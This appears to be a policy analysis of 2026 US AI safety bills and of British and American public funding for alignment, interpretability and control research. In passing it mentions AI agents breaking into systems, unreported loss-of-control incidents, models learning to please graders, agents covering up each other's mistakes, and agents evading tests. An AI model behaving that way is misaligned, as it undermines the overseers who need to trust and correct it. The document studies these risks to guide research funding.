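Opponents say these bills amount to licensing. Chemical Facility Security News, reviewing the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, accepted that it gives the Energy Department no formal power to regulate but called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would surely grow into an active one. The sponsors say in the bill that its purpose is to give Congress test data before it decides how to regulate. The bill sets no pass mark, which supports the sponsors, but the critics can point to its lack of a time limit. A deadline of, say, 30 days for each model would settle much of the argument.

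The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply similarly, calling the under secretary's rulemaking power "narrow" in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The MONITOR Act is openly a licensing bill, and Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If the government is going to hold back models anyway, as it did twice in June 2026, developers seem better off with published criteria than classified ones.

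Nobody yet has a dependable test for loss of control. Anthropic and the British institute got very different results for the same Claude models, so any legal threshold would depend on whose test the regulator used. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill handles this better than the competing bills because it calls for data first and standards a year later. Requiring standards within months may produce bad ones. But the SAFE AI Act delays most of its measures for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem because the models are changing so fast. The Act's emergency orders, which would be available almost immediately, are a reasonable compromise.

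The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would probably hurt open models most. It counts releasing an open-source system as deployment, and anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commerce as a developer. A ten-person company that adapted a large free model for dentists could therefore have to give the Energy Department training data it had never seen, or pay $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this by applying its main duties only to developers that have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI within three years. An American law would also have little power over a Chinese company that posts its weights online, so strict rules might push small American firms toward Chinese models that nobody had tested for hidden misbehavior.

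Exempting open models altogether would be a mistake. Testing before release matters more for them than for any other models because nobody can recall them afterward. Congress could require whoever first trains a large open model to test it, and exempt later users.

Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade association, objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan and said its data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets (ArcaMax). The FRONTIER Act exempts auditors' reports from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk. This exemption protects the companies, but it might keep the public from ever learning which models failed.

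### The votes in September and the administration's position

Bullock said in the summer of 2026 that interest in CAISI might surge once "some scary thing happens". The break-ins by AI agents did cause a surge in interest, but they did not lead to a law. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to put their bill to a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to Senate leaders that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents" with unreleased models. The groups asked for binding government standards and independent audits.

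Senate negotiators were by then working on a broader bill. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, allowed the government to block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. The override was probably an obstacle, since the groups that wanted binding federal rules also wanted states to keep the right to go further. None of the three main bills under discussion in December would override stronger state laws.

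Two senators tried to pass bills by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without debate unless a senator objects. John Kennedy, a Republican, tried in mid-September with his AI Emergency Button Act, another kill-switch bill, and failed (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which has a different title from the NSA bill he had introduced in July. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz objected. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, where both the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and Warner's NSA bill have been pending.

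The president was the larger obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Since June, the administration had said it preferred voluntary reviews, and David Sacks, who advises the president, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Sacks has a point that large companies can bear the cost of evaluators and waiting periods more easily than small ones, but this is a better argument for exempting small developers than for leaving large ones untested.

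The administration's actions have moved closer to the bills than its statements have. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The FRONTIER Act would put much the same requirement into law and specify who may audit and what auditors must look for.

All of these bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won the November elections and will then control the committees, so Cruz will lose his chairmanship. Trump could still veto any bill that passes, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. A bill with Republican sponsors therefore has a better chance than a stronger bill without them, so the SAFE AI Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill are more likely to become law than the MONITOR Act.

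## British public funding for alignment research

Britain needed no new law to begin funding outside alignment research on a larger scale in July 2025. It did so less than six months after renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Companies and charities supplied part of the money, so the announced totals are higher than the amount British taxpayers contributed.

### The Alignment Project

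Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs it as a fund for researchers outside government. The government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced more than £15 million and three kinds of support. Researchers in any relevant discipline could apply for up to £1 million. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered up to £5 million in computing credits for experiments that universities usually can't afford. Private investors could also back companies that wanted to sell alignment tools. In *How to apply*, AISI asked for work on "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems", using both "safety" from its old name and "security" from its new one.

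Applicants had six weeks to send a first proposal. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, staff planned to sort these within a week. Each shortlisted applicant would then spend four weeks improving a full application with a "research sponsor".

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals and 60 won grants. Fewer than 8 percent of applicants were funded, but more than half of those shortlisted were, so most of the rejections came at the shortlisting stage. If AISI kept to its timetable, it turned down about 700 proposals in a week, and probably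 rejected some good but unfamiliar ideas as a result.

Ministers announced the 60 grants on 20 February 2026, along with new backers who had raised the total to £27 million. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round that summer. AISI has since written on the project's website that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

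The same page, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, describes the £27 million as awarded, whereas in February the government had called it available. Neither word means that researchers have spent the money. If the first round used all of it, the average grant was about £450,000, and a second round would have needed new money.

### Three of the projects

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training to reduce its errors. Training can produce different models that make equally few errors, such as one that has learned to do the task and one that has learned what graders like to see. With today's optimizers, it is hard to predict which one training will produce.

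Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behavior is designed to follow a known probability distribution. In principle, researchers could use this to predict how likely training is to end in a given region. The project will test the method at a meaningful scale and check whether it can steer training toward complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. Even if the method works, someone will still have to identify which solutions are aligned.

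LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks where its information came from and how much to trust it. For example, it should give a clinical trial more weight than a forum post when asked whether a drug is safe. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, because a checker without its own aims has less incentive to deceive.

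In the third project, Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economic theory of incentives to AI systems. One of their subjects is memory, since developers can deliberately make an AI system forget things, which an employer can't do with staff. For instance, two agents that forget each other after every job might find it harder to develop a habit of covering up each other's mistakes.

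This research examines why models learn the wrong goals and how to build models that don't. It would not help the police catch fraudsters, and it may be years before any of it affects a commercial model.

### Public, company and charitable money

The project's public backers include AISI itself, the national research funder UKRI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. Its company backers are AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The rest are mostly philanthropies and investment funds, such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

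Neither of the government's two press releases gives the British state's share of the funding. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and almost half of the £12 million added in February. The releases don't make clear whether the total includes AWS's credits. If it does, and AWS provides the full £5 million, OpenAI and AWS together account for about 39 percent. Microsoft's share is not public, and Anthropic is contributing computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

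Canada's part is easier to trace. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects will each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The money comes through the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program at CIFAR, a Canadian research organization.

Companies that pay for a large part of a field could influence what it studies. Martin and Mercer's comparison with tobacco firms applies here too, even though a government body awards the grants. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the new pledges to questions about digital sovereignty (how far Britain depends on foreign technology companies).

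OpenAI has said that its money will affect only how many projects are supported, not which ones are chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. AISI oversees the selection. Direct influence on the first round is also less likely because applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI's pledge became public. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, argued at the launch that alignment was badly under-resourced and that governments, companies and philanthropists had to work on it together. That is a good reason to accept the money, but it doesn't reduce the risk of influence.

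Companies could also influence the research less directly. Researchers who rely on a company's credits may avoid work that would embarrass it. The field could drift toward problems the companies want solved anyway, and away from questions such as whether they should train a particular model. The project's seven advisers include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine, a Google DeepMind scientist. Bengio is also an adviser, and his nonprofit won a grant. AISI didn't explain in its announcement of the awards how it handled that overlap. In a field this small, a panel with no such ties would probably also lack expertise, but AISI could publish each backer's contribution and its own rules on conflicts of interest.

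Charging the companies for this research is otherwise quite fair, since they create the problem and will profit from a solution. A compulsory levy would raise the money without letting any company withdraw it.

### AISI's budget and earlier grants

The Alignment Project is small beside AISI's budget. In the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, the government allocated £240 million to the institute. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that this was part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. Spread evenly over four years, the £240 million would be £60 million a year, close to the £66 million that AISI reports.

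On 24 October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million for AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing and research on AI capabilities and risks, and for technical standards. Its description of the award doesn't mention alignment, but would allow AISI to spend much or very little of the money on it.

AISI had also given grants before the Alignment Project. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it set up a grant scheme for "systemic" AI safety, meaning the safety of the systems and infrastructure around a model. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* explains that the institute had until then focused on how models themselves could be misused or cause harm by accident.

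The Challenge Fund followed in 2025, under the new name, with £5 million for grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes it as research on threats such as misuse and the failure of critical systems. But Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, a notice for applicants, lists the priorities as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, so an alignment researcher who read only the news story might not have known to apply.

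The table lists the main sums.

| Money | Amount | Date | Status | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59 million | 2024 | Announced | British government |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | 2025 | Announced | British government |
| AISI, Spending Review | £240 million | June 2025 | Announced | British government |
| Alignment Project at launch | Over £15 million | July 2025 | Announced | Governments, companies and charities |
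| Alignment Project with new backers | £27 million | February 2026 | Announced as available, later described as awarded | Governments, companies and charities |
| AISI, addition | £120 million | October 2026 | Announced | British government |

These sums shouldn't be added together. The Alignment Project's total already includes contributions from AISI and ARIA, and most of AISI's budget pays for other things, such as tests of hacking skills.

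### Safeguarded AI

ARIA is a public agency that funds risky research with a large possible payoff. Its Safeguarded AI program funds work on mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Suppose an AI system manages an electricity grid. Before it could switch off a power line, a separate "gatekeeper" would need a proof that the action keeps the grid within agreed limits, according to a mathematical model of the grid. The operator then wouldn't have to trust that the AI system was aligned.

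The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the grid. If the model leaves out a hospital's backup supply, the system could cut power to the hospital even though its proof is valid. The approach therefore suits engineering, where people already have good models, much better than office work such as writing briefings, because nobody has a mathematical model of what makes a briefing misleading.

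ARIA's overall budget is far larger. Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025) reports £800 million for ARIA's first five years and at least £1 billion for the four years to 2030. Most of that money pays for research unrelated to AI safety, so the totals don't measure alignment funding.

### Did the security name protect the work?

Some of the evidence suggests that calling AISI a security institute helped alignment research get funding. When Kyle launched the Alignment Project, he linked alignment to "safeguarding our national security", and the government gave AISI £240 million four months after renaming it. Ministers may find spending on mathematical theories of honesty easier to defend if the money goes to a security institute.

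But in the same statement Kyle said alignment had been at the heart of the institute's work "since day one". He was exaggerating, since the early work was mostly testing. Still, AISI was advertising jobs on its alignment team within a month of the renaming, so it must have planned some of this earlier. ARIA, which has no security mandate, also began its program before the renaming.

AISI's size is probably a better explanation. A government needs staff who understand alignment to judge 800 proposals, and few governments have any. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical talent despite paying less than private companies. AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by March 2026, according to DSIT (2026), its parent department at the time. Once it had a large budget and an alignment team, adding a grant program was fairly cheap, especially with other backers sharing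 the cost.

The Spending Review that funded AISI also raised ARIA's budget from an average of £160 million a year to at least £250 million. ARIA had not been renamed, so AISI's funding may reflect the government's wider support for research rather than AISI's change of name.

When ministers announced the grants in February 2026, they argued mainly that alignment would make people trust AI and therefore use it, with security as a secondary argument. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". Political support grew that July, when Burnham moved AISI to the Cabinet Office and, as Computer Weekly reported, gave the AI minister the right to attend Cabinet. These changes may help explain the £120 million in October, but they came too late to explain the Alignment Project.

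When the American institute turned to security, its mandate left out loss of control almost entirely, so adopting the word "security" doesn't by itself protect alignment research. In Britain, the new name seems to have done this research no harm and may have helped a little, but the staff, money and plans already in place probably mattered more.

The October package shows that when governments fund AI safety on security grounds, new money tends to go to biosecurity and cyber defense. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, puts the Budget's funding for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. Of this, the Treasury gave £165 million to biosecurity and £130 million to two cyber defense projects, compared with £120 million for all of AISI's work. Biological and cyber threats are easier to explain to voters, and the money may be well spent. But the second round of alignment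 grants, promised for that summer, had still not been rescheduled, and the Treasury did not commit to funding one when it announced the £120 million.

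## American federal funding for alignment and interpretability research

The American government has no equivalent of the Alignment Project, which is a single fund with a published total. Several agencies pay for parts of this research under different names, so the total depends on what one counts. A reasonable rule is to count a program only if its call for proposals mentions alignment, interpretability (trying to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings), control or robustness. This excludes programs that use AI to design drugs or batteries, even if some of their scientists worry about misalignment.

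A federal funding figure can also refer to a request, an authorization, an appropriation, or an award. The president requests an amount for each fiscal year, which begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year. Congress can authorize a program, which sets a spending limit but provides no money, so a program can have a large authorization and make no awards. Congress appropriates the money separately, and an agency then awards it to researchers.

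| Program or budget line | Amount | How far the money has got | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | $20 million over fiscal years 2023 and 2024 | $10.9 million in announced awards | Yes |
| AI Forge (DARPA, NSF, CAISI) | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first cycle | No awards listed by late November 2026 | Yes |
| AI research at NIST | At least $55 million for fiscal year 2026 | Appropriated | Only in part |
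| CAISI | Up to $10 million of NIST's sum | Appropriated | Only in part |
| CAISI under the AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | Proposed authorization | Not yet |

### The National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of the basic research at American universities. Its clearest contribution to alignment research began in February 2023 with a call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. The call's list of dangerous failures included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", though it never used the word "misalignment". A hospital scheduling system would fail in this way if it shortened its waiting list by dropping the most difficult patients.

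The call also sought methods for inspecting a model's internal logic to find behavior that ordinary testing would miss. NSF planned about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Two charitable funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, were partners in the program, so taxpayers were to pay less than the full $20 million, though the call doesn't give the funders' share.

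NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards. This is close to one year's planned spending and may cover only the first of the two rounds, so it does not establish that NSF held back half the money.

Researchers submitted the last proposals in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the program. They can still apply to broad calls such as NSF's *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* and *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*. Some alignment projects may well win money that way, but the calls cover so much of computer science that counting their entire budgets as alignment funding would be misleading. A fair count would require checking each grant. The closest thing to a successor is a program NSF runs jointly with the military.

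### DARPA and IARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the military, began funding interpretability research through its Explainable AI program in 2017. Two years later IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, started TrojAI to detect backdoors hidden in trained models. More recently, DARPA has asked for AI systems whose behavior people can formally verify. *DARPA Is Funding AI You Can Actually Prove Works* (Almeida, 2026) reports that this program, CLARA, opened in February 2026 and requires open-source code.

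In July 2025 the AI Action Plan called for DARPA to lead a program with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (resistance to attack). The three agencies set up the program and named it AI Forge. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. On 1 June they published a research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), along with a request for information from universities.

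The agenda sets out fifteen problems, several of which directly concern misalignment. One is about "failures of intent", which DARPA divides into goals that developers specified badly and skills that worked in training but fail catastrophically in a new situation. Another is to find out why an agent went wrong after a long series of steps, when investigators can't look inside the model. A third is to build tests that a capable agent can't recognize and game, with teams of human attackers probing for "deception and goal drift".

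The agenda addresses misalignment most explicitly in its discussion of sandboxes, where DARPA wants engineers to assume that an agent may be untrustworthy because of "internal misalignment". CAISI helped guide the agenda, although its own mandate left misalignment out.

Funding has lagged behind the agenda. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request sent to universities, described projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year but gave no total. *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, gives a lower cap of $1.5 million for the first cycle, plus computing power. In August the site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

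By late November, sixteen months after the Action Plan, the site had a second agenda, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, but still listed no awards. The new agenda adds assurance as a fourth research area, and one of its nine problems is how to control AI systems that do research and development by themselves. The British government launched the Alignment Project in the same month as the Action Plan and announced 60 grants within seven months.

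If DARPA made six awards at the cap, AI Forge's first cycle would cost $9 million, slightly less than NSF planned to spend in a year on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Organizers expect a new cycle about every six months, so the program could grow to about $18 million a year, which would still be small by DARPA's standards.

### The Energy Department and NIST

The Energy Department spends heavily on AI, mainly as a tool for science. Brooks (2026), in *Multiple USC-led projects receive U.S. Department of Energy Genesis Mission awards*, describes an initiative to use AI for scientific discovery. The University of Southern California was involved in six of the projects selected that July. Such work may produce better materials or cheaper energy, but it doesn't meet the counting rule. The department's science office is also one of the few places where Congress has been considering more money.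 *Appropriations Update* reports that a House committee proposed $8.53 billion for the office for fiscal year 2027, $125 million more than the year before. That money pays for physics, chemistry and many other things, so the total doesn't measure alignment funding.

For fiscal year 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Up to $10 million was for work through CAISI on "AI research, standards, and testing". Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could comply while giving CAISI less.

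CAISI's annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's, has to cover everything it does, so the share left for alignment research must be small. The Alignment Project's £27 million is more than three times as much, though it isn't annual and some of it came from companies and charities. ABC News reports that even OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money.

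Members of the House Science Committee mostly agree that CAISI's budget is too low. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte called the $20 million a year in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, acknowledging that nobody could yet say how much the center needs. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many top technical experts the center could hire. According to the House Science Committee, members still voted to give CAISI the added task of assessing trends in AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves.

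The enlarged CAISI that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed would also pay for alignment research. Between 40 and 60 percent of its staff would do technical research, including alignment and interpretability. The federation considers the center's current funding precarious, so it wants Congress to fund the center for several years at a time. This is the American proposal closest to the British institute, which both does alignment research and funds it elsewhere.

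### What the president requested and what Congress did

President Trump asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from $9.06 billion to $3.90 billion in fiscal year 2026. Congress instead approved $8.75 billion, a cut of 3.4 percent, according to the *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science research. Trump signed the law on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

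MeriTalk reported that the administration had requested a $325 million cut to NIST's budget. Congress instead raised the budget by $392 million, to $1.85 billion. But spending bills had begun to fund local projects chosen by members of Congress again, and NIST's research account included some of these, so the increase is larger than the gain for NIST's own laboratories.

For fiscal year 2027, Trump asked for nearly the same deep cut to NSF, to $3.96 billion. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved $7 billion, 20 percent less than NSF had. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) lists $725 million for NIST's research programs outside local projects, $119 million below the 2026 level and $4 million below the president's request. These committee figures were not law, and the Senate had rejected deep cuts the year before.

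The committee also told NSF to prioritize research "that aligns with vital national security priorities", including AI and quantum computing, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026). COSSA sees this as part of a trend that steers NSF away from basic science. The committee encouraged NSF to support research on how AI affects society as well. But with NSF's budget falling by a fifth, the subjects the committee called priorities are likely to be the last ones cut.

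### Two calls for proposals

The 2023 NSF call and the 2026 AI Forge call both include research on systems that pursue the wrong goal, the inner workings of models, and failures that ordinary tests don't catch. They differ in their stated reasons for this research and in their conditions.

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 | AI Forge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong goal | "competently achieving unintended objectives" | "learned goals diverge from operator intent" |
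| Where it matters | Healthcare, criminal justice, finance and other high-stakes settings | Military and intelligence missions |
| Defense against attackers | Out of scope | One of the original three research areas |
| Length of a project | Up to three or four years | 12 months |
| Who may lead | No citizenship rule | US citizens and permanent residents |
| Proposals per university | No limit | One per cycle |

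The largest change is in the row on attackers. In 2023, NSF would not consider research on securing systems against adversaries, probably because it already funded such work through its security program. In 2026, a researcher could propose a defense against poisoned training data under the same heading as a study of misaligned goals.

The NSF call required applicants to explain in plain English what "safe" meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would stay safe, and show how they would check. Projects funded by the larger grants also had to include experiments on a real system. NSF ruled out proposals that improved safety only as a by-product of making a system more accurate.

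Under AI Forge, a researcher first has to persuade her university to choose her idea over the others. She writes a five-page abstract on one of the published problems, commits at least a fifth of her time, and may then have to pitch the project to the program's governing council. If she wins, she has a year to produce something she can demonstrate to the council, and should release the results under an open-source license. Her university must also meet basic federal rules on protecting contract information.

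A researcher doesn't have to promise to build a weapon, and much of her experiment could stay the same. But she would probably describe it differently, for example as a way to help an officer trust an agent's report. If she wanted to study how agents that hide mistakes harm patients, she would have trouble fitting that into the published problems.

A weakness of this comparison is that NSF wrote one call, while DARPA, which writes about military missions whoever is president, led the other. Two NSF calls on the same subject, one from before 2025 and one from after, would be much better evidence of a change in government thinking.

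Researchers outside these programs have also used the language of security. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) wrote *CRA and CCC’s Response to the Notice of Request for Information* on behalf of academic computing researchers, in reply to CAISI's January questions about agents. They warned that interpretability "remains far behind capability" and asked NIST to invest in guardrails that could withstand attacks by AI agents. They were answering questions about security, so their wording shows little about how they would describe the same research to another funder.

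### Separating the causes

NSF's program had only two planned rounds, and the second closed seventeen months before the Commerce Department created CAISI, so the dates don't support the claim that the turn to security ended civilian funding for alignment. Officials may have decided against a third round because of the new politics, but they could also have made that decision under Biden.

General cuts to science are another possible explanation. They would have hurt alignment about as much as other kinds of computer science. But Congress cut NSF's budget by only 3.4 percent in 2026, and a $10 million program is about a tenth of one percent of that budget, so the final appropriation didn't force anyone to drop it. The threat of cuts may have mattered more, because an agency that might lose more than half its money has good reason not to start anything new, even if Congress rejects most of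 the cut months later.

Losing staff can have a similar effect even if the budget doesn't change. Program officers write the calls for proposals, find reviewers and recommend which proposals to fund, so if enough of them leave, an agency may struggle to award the money it has. Congress was worried enough about layoffs that it required 45 days' notice of them in the 2026 law. CAISI has also lost staff, but the removal of its director in April 2026 shows that such losses can be hard to separate from politics.

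Charities helped pay for the NSF program, so it might have ended if they had preferred to make grants themselves. Companies also fund university research directly. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* describes a company called Mace AI paying for one doctoral student. More importantly, companies hire the people who would otherwise apply for grants. A federal official might reasonably decide that a field with rich backers no longer needs public help.

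DARPA takes the opposite view, that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no quick profit. This seems right for some problems, such as keeping an agent from carrying secrets between classified networks. It is less convincing for agents that ignore their operators, since commercial customers dislike those too.

NSF's public grant database, which summarizes each project, could help separate these causes. Suppose alignment grants fell from $20 million to $12 million over two years, while other computing grants fell by 25 percent. The same percentage cut would have left alignment with $15 million. The additional $3 million drop would need another explanation, such as the new security priorities, the loss of a few program officers or the withdrawal of a charity.

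Records of applications would help to choose among these explanations. If researchers had left for companies, applications would fall before awards did. If NSF had lost too many staff, applications would stay steady, but decisions would slow and money would go unspent. If priorities had changed, the total might stay the same, but more of the winning projects would be about attackers and fewer about unintended goals. The best evidence would be proposals that were rejected, then accepted after the same researcher reworded them. NSF doesn't publish rejected proposals, so only the agency or the researchers could supply both versions.

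The available evidence supports a few limited conclusions. CAISI's budget was $10 million in mid-2025, around the time of its renaming, and the ceiling for 2026 was the same, so the turn to security did not change the center's funding. AI Forge is the strongest evidence of a direct effect, because the Action Plan itself put DARPA in charge. If officials had chosen NSF to lead the program instead, it would probably have had longer grants and more civilian examples. It is unclear whether it would have had more money, since the president wanted to cut NSF's budget.

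### What defense money does to the field

One argument for taking defense money is that defense research has more political support than civilian research. In 2026 Trump asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half, but that same year his administration started a program on interpretability and control. An official who wanted to fund the same research to help hospital patients would have had a much harder time. DARPA can also offer access to the newest models and the computing power to run them, which many universities lack.

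Universities certainly want DARPA's AI Forge program. The *AI Forge* webpage reports nearly 130 responses to the June request and presents them as proof of urgent national demand. They are weaker evidence than that, because a university had to write only eight pages and did not commit to anything by responding. Alignment researchers have noticed the program too. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* invited universities to apply and appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many of these researchers publish their work.

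The results could be useful well beyond the military. A method that shows why an AI agent misled an intelligence analyst should also work on one that misled an accountant, and an open-source license would let the accountant's software supplier use it. Much of the early internet similarly came out of DARPA's research.

The organizers treat the projects as fundamental research, the government's term for work whose results scientists normally publish. That makes secrecy, the most common objection, a weak one for now. The June request included a question about whether each university could handle classified work, which suggests that DARPA may want some later. Any alignment research that the intelligence agencies already do in secret is missing from every public count, and other researchers can't check it or build on it.

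The stronger objection is that defense money narrows the questions researchers study. AI Forge's agenda includes sandboxes that contain an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness" and ways to correct an agent without disrupting operations, though researchers will sometimes find that a kind of agent is too unreliable to use at all. The agenda's starting position on systems that keep learning after deployment is that the operational benefits outweigh the risks. A researcher who suspects otherwise is unlikely to choose to work on those systems.

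The sponsors also shape the work. Eleven of the thirteen government sponsors on the program's website are military or intelligence bodies, including the Navy and US Cyber Command. They will naturally care most about whether an agent obeys its operator. In DARPA's announcement, *AI Forge*, the NSF official Erwin Gianchandani promised "advancements in AI capabilities", which most people who worry about losing control of AI are not hoping for. Better control makes agents more useful, so the two aims overlap, but a program that judges its success by new capabilities may neglect research that only shows what could go wrong.

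One-year projects also favor building tools over basic research. A team can build a better monitor in twelve months, but it can't do much to explain why training produces deceptive models, and a doctoral student needs several years of funding. The mathematical work on honesty that the British institute supports would fit badly into a program that ends with a demonstration, and NSF's longer grants suited that kind of work better.

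The citizenship rules may matter most, because American computer science depends heavily on people from abroad. A foreign professor on a work visa can join an AI Forge project but can't lead or co-lead it. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a separate justification and identity documents and get approval before taking part in the pitch. Since each university can enter only one proposal, administrators may find it simpler to pick a team that needs no approvals.
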